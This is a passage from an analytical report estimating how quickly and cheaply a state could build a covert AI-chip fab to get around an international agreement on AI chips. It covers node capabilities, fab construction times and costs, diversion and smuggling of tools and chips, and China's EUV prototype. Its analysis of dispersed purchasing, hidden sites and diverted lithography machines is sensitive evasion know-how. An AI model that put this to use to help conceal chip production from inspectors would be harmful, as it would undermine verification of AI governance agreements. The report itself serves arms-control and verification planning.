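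Old chips can also handle signal and image analysis, because the models are fairly small and the work divides easily among separate machines. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition model, needs about 8 billion operations per image. Google's 28 nm chip could process over 1,000 images a second at a tenth of its rated speed. One wafer would supply about 100 of these chips at a 60% yield.

In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told a US Senate committee that AI was creating an age of individually targeted warfare. He cited Israel's strikes on Iranian leaders in June 2025 and the drones Ukraine launched from inside Russia that month. Chips made on mature nodes can probably run the recognition and image analysis behind such operations, so an agreement on AI chips would do little to prevent them.

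Running a trained large model for many users is more demanding. A state that had stolen or downloaded a model could skip training, but it would still have to move the model's parameters from memory to the processor repeatedly. Memory bandwidth therefore matters more than arithmetic for much of this work, which favours older nodes. IFP found that the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, offers about as much bandwidth per dollar as the newer B300.

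The American company Groq has shown that 14 nm chips can run a large language model without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Groq keeps the whole model in memory on the processors themselves. Each processor holds only 230 megabytes, so running Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 576 chips, or about 13 wafers at a 60% yield. This method avoids the HBM shortage but becomes expensive for the largest models, which have ten or more times as many parameters. Chips made at 7 nm are clearly capable of running large models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that Chinese companies had begun running leading open models on Huawei's Ascends and on chips from another Chinese designer, Cambricon.

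The node matters most for training frontier models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in 2020 and reportedly trained GPT-4 on A100s two years later, so both 14 nm and 7 nm chips have been used to train what were then the world's best models. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, so DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Ascends looks more like a software problem than a limit of the node.

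*Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the number of chips in leading clusters has since grown 1.6-fold a year, and performance per chip has grown at the same rate. A state stuck on one node would get little of the gain in performance per chip, so it would need about 2.5 times as many chips every year to keep up. IFP estimates that a generation of chips is used for frontier training for roughly four years. By that measure, 7 nm remains adequate for models a few years behind the leaders, 14 nm would require a very large cluster, and 28 nm is practical only for a state willing to accept slow training runs far below today's frontier. If an agreement froze the frontier, all of these nodes would stay useful for longer.

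### What 7 nm production delivers in 2026

Huawei's chips are the best evidence of what a country can produce without EUV. The newest, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor dies. The 950PR has slower memory and handles the first stage of answering a query, when the model reads the user's input. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has HBM and about as much memory bandwidth as an H100, but performs 8-bit arithmetic at half the H100's speed.

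Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's 5.9 million amount to 23 million. Huawei therefore produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Its annual output would still be enough to fill a frontier data centre, since it exceeds the computing power of the largest known AI site in mid-2026.

Earlier forecasts were lower. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) collected analysts' predictions that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or 1–2% of a US total of 6.89 million. Feith still relied on these figures in June 2026. IFP counts Huawei's 910C as a fifth of a B300, and Epoch AI counts it as 0.8 of an H100, so one B300-equivalent in IFP's figures equals about four H100-equivalents. The forecasts for Huawei therefore convert to roughly 250,000 to 640,000 H100-equivalents.

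Huawei's use of slower memory explains part of the difference. The percentages also differ because IFP compares Huawei with all American chip designers, while Epoch AI compares it only with Nvidia. In a forecast meant to be generous, CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, which it called double the highest public estimate, but Epoch AI now gives the same number.

Only part of this output shows what SMIC can make. About 430,000 of the 2026 chips are 910Cs, which reportedly relied heavily on TSMC's dies. That leaves about 535,000 H100-equivalents from the 950s. As late as October 2025, IFP wrote that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found processor dies from TSMC, and that China might not yet have made such chips in volume.

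SMIC seems to have enough wafer capacity. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafer starts per month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and thought Huawei's Ascend chips needed at most 20,000. But many of SMIC's dies are defective. IFP cites yields of 5% to 20% for Ascends, compared with a likely 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan analysts, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package.

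Yields that low can cancel the advantage of a newer node. At a 12.5% yield, the middle of IFP's range, making enough 910Cs to match 100,000 H100s would take about 25,000 wafers. Matching them with V100s, which use an older and simpler process, would take 21,000 wafers at a 60% yield. A state that could not master 7 nm might therefore get as much computing power per wafer from 14 nm, and sooner, though the chips would use more electricity.

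### Stacked dies and two-dimensional materials

Huawei hopes to get around the limits of DUV by stacking one layer of logic on top of another, which it calls LogicFolding. It reports that its first stacked phone chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors for its footprint. An AI processor is much harder to stack because it is larger and runs hotter, and both dies must work. In Epoch AI's example, if the defect density allowed half of two-die phone stacks to work, about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei does not plan to release a stacked version of its Ascend AI processor until 2030.

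Two-dimensional semiconductors are a more distant prospect. These are sheets of material a few atoms thick, such as molybdenum disulfide, that could replace silicon in very small transistors. In 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a working processor made from such a material, called WUJI. It had 5,900 transistors and ran at about 1,000 cycles a second, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at nearly 2 billion cycles a second. WUJI is closer to the first microprocessors of the 1970s than to any AI chip. A company that grew out of the Fudan research opened a pilot line in Shanghai in early 2026 and planned to start with circuits comparable to 90 nm silicon. Its targets for the end of the decade are much more ambitious, but a state deciding now how to equip a secret fab could not count on the technology.

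## How long does a new fab take to build, and what does it cost?

An experienced chipmaker working openly usually needs two to four years to get from breaking ground to volume production. For a line of 2,000 wafer starts per month, the building and machines would cost roughly $300 million at 28 nm and $1 billion at 5 nm. Two newcomers, Rapidus in Japan and Tata in India, expect to take about four years or more, even with government money, foreign partners and open help from their suppliers.

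### The stages of an open project

A fab needs a steady supply of water and power, and a site with little vibration. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021) cites estimates that a modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day and that a leading-edge one can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. A 2,000-wafer line would use far less, but its supply would have to be just as steady. When the Texas power grid failed in February 2021, Samsung's fab there shut down for several weeks, at a cost of more than $270 million. Vibration disturbs the machines, so builders prefer sites without earthquakes and far from railways and highways. Many of the world's fabs are nevertheless in Taiwan and Japan, where earthquakes are common.

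Crews then put up the shell, the building that will house the machines, while other crews build the substation, the water purification plant and the gas supply. The shell contains the cleanroom, where fans push filtered air down past the machines to carry dust away. Pumps and chemical lines usually sit on the floor below.

Installing the machines, or tools, is a large plumbing and wiring job. Semiconductor Digest describes a very large fab with 40,000 square metres of cleanroom and 2,000 tools, each with about 50 connections to utilities and process supplies. Fitters would have to make and test about 100,000 connections in such a fab.

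The next step is qualification, in which engineers run test wafers on each tool, then send wafers through the whole process. Because a wafer takes months to finish, even a few full runs can take most of a year. Chipmakers also stress finished chips, commonly for 1,000 hours, to see how soon they fail. Volume production begins when enough of the chips work to make it worthwhile. The company then adds tools until it reaches full capacity, which often takes another year or more.

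Published schedules rarely give a duration for each stage, but the dates of recent projects give a rough idea.

| Interval | Project | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Large US fabs | 12–18 |
| Breaking ground to first tools | Rapidus (2023–24) | 15 |
| | TSMC Arizona, first fab (2021–22) | 20 |
| | TSMC Arizona, third fab (planned, 2025–27) | 29 |
| First EUV tool to start of pilot line | Rapidus (2024–25) | 4 |
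| First tools to volume production | TSMC Arizona, second fab (planned, 2026–27) | 7–14 |
| | TSMC Arizona, first fab (2022–24) | 22–24 |

Much of this work can overlap. Companies order tools early, because some take more than a year to arrive, and install them as crews finish each part of the cleanroom. Engineers can also develop the manufacturing process at another site. TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan, then transfers them to its fabs abroad once they work.

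Other steps have to wait for earlier ones. Fitters cannot connect a tool until its cleanroom area is clean and has power, and no wafer can go through the whole process until the fab has at least one working tool of every necessary type. One late tool can therefore delay the first finished wafer even if hundreds of others are ready.

### VerWey's 635 fabs

VerWey's brief for CSET has the broadest published data on construction times. It uses an industry database, the World Fab Forecast, and covers about 635 fabs that started construction in 1990 or later and began production by December 2020. All were new fabs rather than expansions of existing ones. On average, they took 682 days, or a little over 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production.

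| Region | Average days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 21 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| The Americas | 736 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |

The gap in fab construction times between China and the United States has widened. American fabs took an average of 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, while China's average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. China also gained far more experience, building 95 new fabs in the 2010s while the United States built 22. VerWey cautions that foreign companies such as Samsung and TSMC owned most of the advanced fabs in China, so the Chinese average partly reflects their experience.

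The 32 Chinese fabs with a capacity of at least 100,000 wafer starts per month took 655 days to build on average, less than the average for all Chinese fabs. This comparison doesn't control for who built the fabs or what they made. Still, there is little reason to expect a very small fab to be much faster to build, since it would need the same kinds of utilities, cleanroom and tools.

VerWey counts the days from the start of construction to the start of production. This leaves out design, permits, and any time spent after production begins on raising the share of chips that work. The sample also excludes fabs that companies abandoned or had not finished by the end of 2020, and most of the builders already had a working process. If the tools are available, 682 days is a fair estimate of the time to build and equip a secret fab, but it is a poor guide to how long a newcomer would take to make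 useful chips.

Blaschitz, of the fab builder Exyte, counts from an earlier point, the start of permitting and design. According to Semiconductor Digest, he put the time until a fab can start wafers at 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, and described a very large fab in Taiwan that took about 20. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives a Taiwanese average of 19 months from permitting to handover. Exyte sells construction services, but its figures fit VerWey's reasonably well. Taiwanese fabs take about as long from permitting in Exyte's figures as they do from the start of construction in VerWey's, which suggests that permitting adds little time there.

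### The price of capacity

Analysts usually compare fabs by capital cost per 1,000 wafer starts per month. The figures in the table are announced budgets or industry estimates divided by planned capacity. They are only roughly comparable because they come from different years and some budgets cover more than one node.

| Node | Project or estimate | Total, $ billion | Wafer starts per month | $ million per 1,000 |
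|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | SMIC, Shanghai (2021 plan) | 8.9 | 100,000 | 90 |
| 28 nm, some 12/16 nm | TSMC Kumamoto (2022 plan) | 8.6 | 55,000 | 160 |
| 28 nm and older | Tata, Dholera (2024 plan) | 11 | 50,000 | 220 |
| 14 nm and below | SMIC, Shanghai (2020 plan) | 9.1 | 35,000 | 260 |
| 5 nm | Creative Strategies' estimate | 16 | 50,000 | 320 |
| 5 nm | TSMC Arizona, first fab | 12–13 | 20,000 | 600–650 |
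| 3 nm | IBS estimate | 20 | 50,000 | 400 |
| 3 nm | TSMC Arizona, second fab | 27–28 | 30,000 | 900–930 |
| 2 nm | IBS and Creative Strategies | 28–30 | 50,000 | 560–600 |

The 5 nm and 2 nm estimates come from Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, which expresses more confidence in the steep rise in costs than in their exact level. The consulting firm IBS's estimate for 2 nm, reported in Morphy's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*, is nearly the same. The Arizona figures come from SemiAnalysis's 2022 interpretation of TSMC's spending plans.

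TSMC's first Arizona fab costs about twice as much per wafer as the general estimate for its node. Expensive construction explains only part of this. Semiconductor Digest reports that fab construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, but the tools cost about the same. If the building is 20% of the total in Taiwan, as Exyte's figures imply, doubling its cost raises the total by 20%. The rest may come from the fab's small size and from shared facilities that later fabs will also use. TSMC's original $12 billion also covered all project spending through 2029, including some non-capital costs.

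The same arithmetic reconciles conflicting estimates of how capital cost splits between building and tools. VerWey puts the shell at 20–40% of the total, while Exyte puts equipment at over 80%. If a building is 20% of the total, doubling its cost raises its share to about a third. The share is similar at Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, where Quartz reports a $17 billion budget with $6 billion for construction and $11 billion for machinery. Lithography machines alone can account for about 20% of a plant's total cost.

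The next table gives illustrative costs for a 2,000-wafer line, assuming $150 million per 1,000 wafer starts per month at 28 nm, $300 million at 7 nm and $500 million at 5 nm, and that the building accounts for 20–35% of the cost. The 7 nm figure is interpolated. It is slightly above SMIC's budget for 14 nm and below because the extra exposures needed without EUV reduce the number of wafers a given set of tools can process.

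| Node | Whole line | Building | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $300 million | $60–105 million | $195–240 million |
| 7 nm | $600 million | $120–210 million | $390–480 million |
| 5 nm | $1 billion | $200–350 million | $650–800 million |

These prices are probably too low, because a state can't buy a fraction of a machine. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* reports that TSMC's 5 nm process uses EUV on up to 14 layers, and that each layer takes one EUV machine for every 45,000 or so wafer starts per month. A 2,000-wafer line would need 0.6 of a machine, so the state would have to buy a whole one, and a second if it wanted a spare. Each would be about $183 million at the price Quartz gives for the previous generation. The same rounding applies to every other kind of tool, so the true price could be considerably higher.

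Many states could afford the line even if it cost several times more. At a 60% yield, it could make about 0.9 million H100-class processors a year. Buying that many finished H100s would cost about $28 billion. A matching memory line would cost at least as much as the processor line. If memory capacity cost no more than 28 nm capacity, the memory line would need about $1.4 billion for 9,600 wafer starts per month.

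These prices all assume the owner already knows how to make the chips. A newcomer must also pay to acquire that knowledge, which can cost more than a small production line. By June 2026 the Japanese government had put 2.6 trillion yen, more than $15 billion, into Rapidus, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). Part of that pays for a much larger fab than the one priced here, but Rapidus has also spent years developing its process and has yet to begin commercial production.

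### Four recent fabs

Two of the four projects below belong to TSMC, the most experienced company in the business, and the other two belong to companies that had never run a commercial fab.

| | TSMC Kumamoto | TSMC Arizona, first fab | Rapidus, Hokkaido | Tata, Dholera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned node | 28/22 nm and 16/12 nm | 5 nm class | 2 nm | 28 nm and older |
| Source of the process | Its own | Its own | Licence from IBM | Partnership with PSMC |
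| Ground broken | April 2022 | April 2021 | September 2023 | March 2024 |
| Production | December 2024 | Late 2024 | October 2027 to March 2028 (planned) | First wafer in 2028 (expected) |
| Months from ground to production | 32 | 42–44 | 49–54 | 46–57 |
| Money | $8.6 billion planned | $12–13 billion | 2.6 trillion yen of state funding so far | $11 billion planned |
| Status, late 2026 | Operating | Increasing output | Pilot line | Under construction |

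Kumamoto had close to ideal conditions. TSMC had been making 28 nm chips since 2011, the Japanese government paid much of the cost, and crews worked around the clock. The building opened in February 2024, 22 months after construction began. Volume production started ten months later, for a total of about 32 months, which is still much longer than VerWey's 19-month average for Japan. Part of the difference may come from how completion is defined, since a fab can start production well before its owner announces volume production.

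A second fab is under construction on the site. Blackridge Research's *Top 10 Largest Semiconductor Fabs in the World 2026* lists the first at 12,000 to 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of what TSMC planned. The shortfall is probably due more to weak demand for older chips than to technical difficulty.

In Arizona, TSMC took about a year longer with a newer process that it had also already mastered. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* notes that the United States had not built fabs on a large scale for more than 20 years, so few American builders had the necessary experience. TSMC also had trouble staffing the project. Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the fab was profitable and still increasing its output. TSMC planned to move tools into the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. GeekRadar's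 *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the target for volume production at the second fab. TSMC broke ground on the fifth on 4 December.

Rapidus is the nearest open equivalent to a state trying to reach an advanced node from nothing. Eight Japanese companies founded it in 2022 to make 2 nm chips with IBM's technology. It built its fab quickly, receiving an EUV machine 15 months after breaking ground and starting the pilot line after 19 months, in April 2025. The first transistors worked that July.

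Getting from transistors to a product has been much harder for Rapidus. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) describes difficulty with SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. AI chips contain a great deal of it, and even a small block needs huge numbers of nearly identical transistors to work together. Rapidus missed an SRAM milestone in the summer of 2026, and its yields were improving slowly, according to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026).

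In December Rapidus postponed its AI chips to April 2028 at the earliest, 55 months after it broke ground. Simpler chips are still due between October 2027 and March 2028, probably in small numbers. Rapidus says customers' growing demands caused the delay. A state making chips for itself could accept a less ambitious design, but it would still need working SRAM.

Tata's fab in India shows that a newcomer can be slow even with older technology. Tata broke ground at Dholera, Gujarat, in March 2024 with PSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker that specialises in mature nodes. *India's first Aatmanirbhar Chip Fab* (Pereira, 2025) gives the planned capacity as 50,000 wafers a month. The government first promised chips by the end of 2026. In September 2026 the responsible minister said the first wafer would probably come in 2028 (Hindustan Times, *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely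 in 2028*, 2026).

Tata's first chips will also be less advanced than advertised, with production starting at 90 nm rather than 28 nm, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm*. Tata says the project is on track, and Webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026) describes the fab as in an advanced stage of construction. But Tata is still building after 33 months, while Rapidus had a pilot line running after 19. India had no commercial fab before this one and is building a new industrial city around it, including the power supply and chemical warehouses. Japan already had experienced engineers, suppliers and contractors.

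Inexperience slowed Tata's construction and Rapidus's work on its manufacturing process. A state with a large chip industry might avoid construction delays, but it could still face process delays if it chose a node it had never made.

### What a state could save

Governments can exempt their own projects from permits. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a 2017 White House report that found permits could take 12–18 months for larger American fabs. A state could save most of that time compared with an American schedule. This would not reduce VerWey's 682 days, because VerWey starts counting after permitting.

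A state would also not have to wait for customers or subsidies. TrendForce lists delays at all three large American projects of the early 2020s (TSMC's, Intel's and Samsung's) and attributes Samsung's to missing subsidies. Companies also slow construction when they expect weak demand. Average construction times therefore include some pauses unrelated to engineering, which a determined government could avoid. VerWey's data do not separate planned pauses from other delays, so how much time this would save is a matter of judgement.

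Unlimited money would probably help less. A government could pay for night shifts, spare machines and duplicate orders, but Kumamoto's crews already worked around the clock. Rapidus also had trouble with SRAM despite its funding. More wafers and engineers can speed up experiments, but each wafer still takes months to finish. It seems plausible that unlimited money would save up to six months, though there is no published case in which this was measured.

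### What secrecy would add

A secret project would have to spread its purchases among many buyers or suppliers so that no one could recognise a fab from its orders. This would make deliveries harder to coordinate, and a single missing tool could stop the whole line. Obtaining restricted tools might take far longer than finishing the building.

A secret fab would probably also have to do without the engineers whom toolmakers normally send to install and repair their machines. In October 2022, new US export rules led American toolmakers to withdraw staff from YMTC, a Chinese memory company. YMTC kept its plant running, but its tools were already working and its engineers knew them, whereas a secret fab would have to start up unfamiliar machines without help. YMTC also lost access to new American tools at the time, so we can't tell how much losing the engineers mattered by itself.

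A special site, perhaps underground or inside another factory, would complicate construction because the heat, exhaust and vibration that an ordinary fab handles with a large open site would all need special engineering. The extra cost would be bearable. McKinsey estimates that construction accounts for 10–15% of the cost of making wafers over the life of a 28 nm fab, so doubling construction costs would raise that total by only 10–15%. The construction time is harder to estimate because no one has published a schedule for a fab built in secret.

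The adjustments below are illustrative. Only the saving on permits has a measured duration behind it.

| Adjustment | Effect in months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No permits | −12 to −18 from a US schedule; 0 from VerWey's average | Evidence |
| No waiting for customers or subsidies | Unknown saving | Evidence of delays, judgement on their size |
| Unlimited budget | 0 to −6 | Judgement |
| Dispersed purchasing, apart from restricted tools | 0 to +12 | Judgement |
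| No help from toolmakers | +6 to +12 | Judgement, with weak support from YMTC |
| Special site | +3 to +12 | Judgement |

Secrecy would add 9–36 months if a state took each of the extra steps in sequence. Buying tools and preparing the site can overlap, and spending more might recover some of the time, so this estimate assumes a net delay of 6–24 months. An experienced state that could build openly in 22–32 months, the range between VerWey's average and Kumamoto's time, would then need about two and a half to four and a half years from breaking ground. A newcomer on a schedule like Rapidus's or Tata's, 46–57 months, would need about four and a half to seven years. Both ranges assume that the state can get every tool it needs by the time the cleanroom is ready. They run only to the start of production, when many of the chips may still not work.

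## Where would a secret fab get its tools?

A state could equip a secret fab by diverting tools from legal uses, copying existing machines or developing its own. Diversion might take one to three years, while developing an EUV machine could take more than twenty.

### The tools that are hardest to replace

Five companies make an estimated 80–85% of the world's chipmaking tools by value, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The ratings in the last column of the table are a judgement about a state with some chip industry of its own.

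| Tool | Task | Leading makers | Difficulty of replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Prints the finest patterns in fewer steps | ASML only | Extreme |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Prints fine patterns through a layer of water, which sharpens the image | ASML, Nikon | Very high |
| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects and checks that layers line up | KLA, Applied Materials | High |
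| Coating and developing | Applies the light-sensitive resist and develops the pattern | Tokyo Electron | Medium |
| Ion implantation | Adds atoms that change how silicon conducts | Applied Materials, Axcelis | Medium |
| Etching and deposition | Removes and adds thin films | Lam, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | Low to high, depending on the step |
| Cleaning | Removes particles and residue between steps | Screen, Tokyo Electron, Lam | Low |

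Lithography machines are the hardest tools to get because so few companies can make them. ASML has about 83% of the market. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* names Canon and Nikon as the only other companies that can make them, and puts lithography at nearly a quarter of world spending on chipmaking tools. ASML buys all its lenses and mirrors from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and has told investors that it could hardly stay in business without that supplier.

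Chinese companies have made more progress with other tools. They supplied 14% of the Chinese tool market in 2023, up from 6% in 2020, mostly outside lithography. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) predicted that the Shanghai company AMEC would win the Chinese market for common etching tools whatever the United States did. It found no Chinese rival in the very cold etching used to make advanced flash memory, but a line making AI processors would not need it.

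Even the easier tools are hard to make by the standards of most industries, and a fab needs all of them. Inspection tools may be the most serious gap after lithography, because engineers have to find defects before they can remove them.

### Huawei's fab network

Huawei is the best-documented case of a company acquiring foreign tools despite export controls. In 2019 the US government put it on the Entity List, a list of companies that American firms need a licence to supply. With heavy state support, Huawei then began to assemble a group of companies covering every stage of chipmaking, from materials and tools to memory and advanced processors.

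Patel and colleagues estimate that this network's spending on foreign tools rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. More than half the equipment came from American companies. Many of the network's companies were not on the Entity List, so they could import most types of tools legally. Patel and colleagues call this sanctions evasion and argue that nobody can control how a fab uses a machine once it is in the country. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker that analysts usually count as part of the network.

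The House committee's data come from the five toolmakers. China spent $38 billion on their products and services in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of their worldwide revenue. Four of the five got 45% of their revenue from China between 2022 and 2024 from companies that the United States has since restricted. The committee also found that Lam may have moved some sales from restricted companies to newer companies that acted as substitutes, which the US government restricted only later, possibly in December 2024. The committee did not look for illegal sales and did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

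The tools for a 7 nm line of 2,000 wafer starts per month would cost roughly $390–480 million at the prices estimated above. That is 5–7% of what Huawei's network spent on tools in 2024 and about 1% of what China spent, so someone looking only at spending could easily miss the purchase.

But Huawei was buying in a market where most of these sales were legal. An agreement that required states to declare their fabs could also require toolmakers to report where every machine went, and the House committee has already recommended tracking the location of tools sold to China. Bloomberg reported on Huawei's network in 2023, and by October 2024 Patel and colleagues were identifying its fabs in satellite images. The case is good evidence of how fast a rich buyer can equip fabs, but weaker evidence that it could do so unnoticed.

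### Why lithography machines are harder to divert than chips

The evidence of large-scale diversion is better for AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power at the time, and about as much as a 2,000-wafer line could make in nine months at a 60% yield.

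Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first started from indictments and news reports of chips that went missing outside China, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Its median was 530,000. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each might sell, and its median was 700,000. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that journalists and investigators had found between 10% and 80% of the smuggling, and the evidence doesn't support a much narrower range.

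This suggests that export controls alone would not stop a determined buyer from getting equipment. But smugglers handled several hundred thousand chips, many of them in small lots, and a chip works in any suitable server without its maker's help. Lithography machines differ in three ways:

- **Numbers.** ASML makes about 130 immersion DUV machines a year and fewer EUV machines, so one missing machine is far more noticeable than a thousand missing chips.
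- **Installation.** An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes. As Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, describes, ASML sends it by cargo plane, and it needs extensive installation and calibration.
- **Service.** Lithography machines need spare parts and regular adjustment for as long as they run, and ASML normally provides both.

It is unclear how long a diverted machine would keep running without ASML. Patel and colleagues thought that if the United States cut off all tools and service containing American technology, existing Chinese fabs might be inoperable within six months. YMTC's experience in 2022 suggests that a fab can last longer after losing its vendor's engineers, though YMTC had a full set of working machines. A secret fab with a stock of spare parts would probably keep running for some time, but its output would fall.

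In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's leaders that an EUV machine might already be operating in China. The US government has published no evidence of this. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any part specially designed for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). The company also argues that nobody could move such a machine, let alone run it, without its knowledge (Gore-Langton 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

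ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is persuasive for EUV. It is much weaker for DUV, because ASML has sold DUV machines for decades, older ones are resold, and most of the immersion machines it sold in 2024 went to China. An agreement's first inventory would therefore need to include every lithography machine in storage or awaiting resale. Otherwise, a state could divert one it already owned.

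Huawei's network took about two years to go from almost no foreign tools to billions of dollars' worth a year. One to three years is a reasonable estimate for getting the tools for a small DUV line if sales are still legal or the state already owns undeclared machines. If inspectors tracked every lithography machine, there would be no good basis for an estimate. There is also no good basis for estimating how long it would take to divert an EUV machine, because there is no confirmed case.

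### The Shenzhen prototype

If a state can't divert a machine, it might copy one. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* revealed the most ambitious known attempt, a Chinese EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The article relies mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. Chinese authorities did not comment.

The project was part of a government drive for self-sufficiency in chips that began about six years earlier. In 2019 China started an aggressive campaign to recruit semiconductor experts working abroad, and former ASML engineers later built the prototype. Reuters' sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components from EUV and DUV machines. Huawei coordinated a wider network of companies and state institutes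 that involved thousands of engineers.

Some of the prototype's parts came from older ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets. Two sources said it also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, though Canon said it was unaware of this and Nikon declined to comment. A state without access to second-hand machines would have had to make those parts itself.

The team finished the prototype in early 2025. It filled nearly an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The engineers had tried and failed to match ASML's dimensions, then made the machine much larger to get more power. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius. The prototype produced EUV light this way, but it had not made a working chip.

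The optics were the main obstacle. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine must focus it with mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss takes months to make each mirror. An optics institute in Changchun found a way to bring the light into the prototype's optical system, but the mirrors still needed a lot of work.

The Chinese government wanted the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Counting from 2019, that would be 9 to 11 years. Meeting either date would mean going from prototype to working chips in three to five years. ASML took eighteen years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China has the advantage of knowing that the technology works and what a finished machine looks like. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that success was technically feasible and "just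 a question of timeline".

### EUV in late 2026

No one has yet reported a working chip from the Shenzhen machine. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October that China was developing its own EUV lithography. The same month, a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source that it said used 90% Chinese parts. Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026) puts the light source three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability as the main problems.

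ASML's production machines use light sources of 250 watts or more. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China's announcements of EUV progress may be meant partly to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless.

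These forecasts differ partly because they cover different milestones. The 2028 and 2030 dates are for a first working chip, Langdao Silex's three to five years are for a light source alone, and Jo's experts were asked about a complete machine for commercial use. Such milestones can be years apart, as they were for ASML. Its first pre-production machines, delivered in 2010 and 2011, had light sources of roughly 10 watts and printed only a few wafers an hour. Chipmakers used them for research, and commercial chips followed eight or nine years later. If China is now at about that stage and moves at the same pace, it would reach commercial production around 2035.

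A secret fab might not need an EUV machine as fast as a commercial one. If an ASML machine with a 250-watt source prints 125 wafers an hour, and speed is proportional to power, a 15-watt machine would print 7.5 wafers an hour. If each wafer needs 14 EUV exposures, the most that TSMC's 5 nm process uses, a 15-watt machine running 70% of the time could process about 270 wafers a month. At a 60% yield, that would be enough for 100,000 H100-class processors in ten months. If the machine ran only 20% of the time, the same output would take almost three years.

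So low power alone would not rule out a small EUV line. But the calculation assumes good mirrors and a stable source, which China still seems to lack. It also leaves out the years engineers would need to develop a process on such an unreliable machine.

### East Germany's one-megabit chip

East Germany tried to copy an advanced chip industry in the 1980s. Western export controls barred it from buying modern chipmaking equipment, so its foreign intelligence and trade officials covertly acquired machines, documents and sample chips from the West. The effort was broader than copying a single tool, but it shows what a state could achieve with stolen technology and almost unlimited political support.

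East Germany made microelectronics a priority in 1977. In 1986 it ordered a crash programme to produce a one-megabit memory chip, which Japanese companies were already making in volume. The state-owned company Carl Zeiss Jena led the work, with a research centre in Dresden. Zeiss had expertise in precision optics that few countries could match, and it built some of its own lithography machines.

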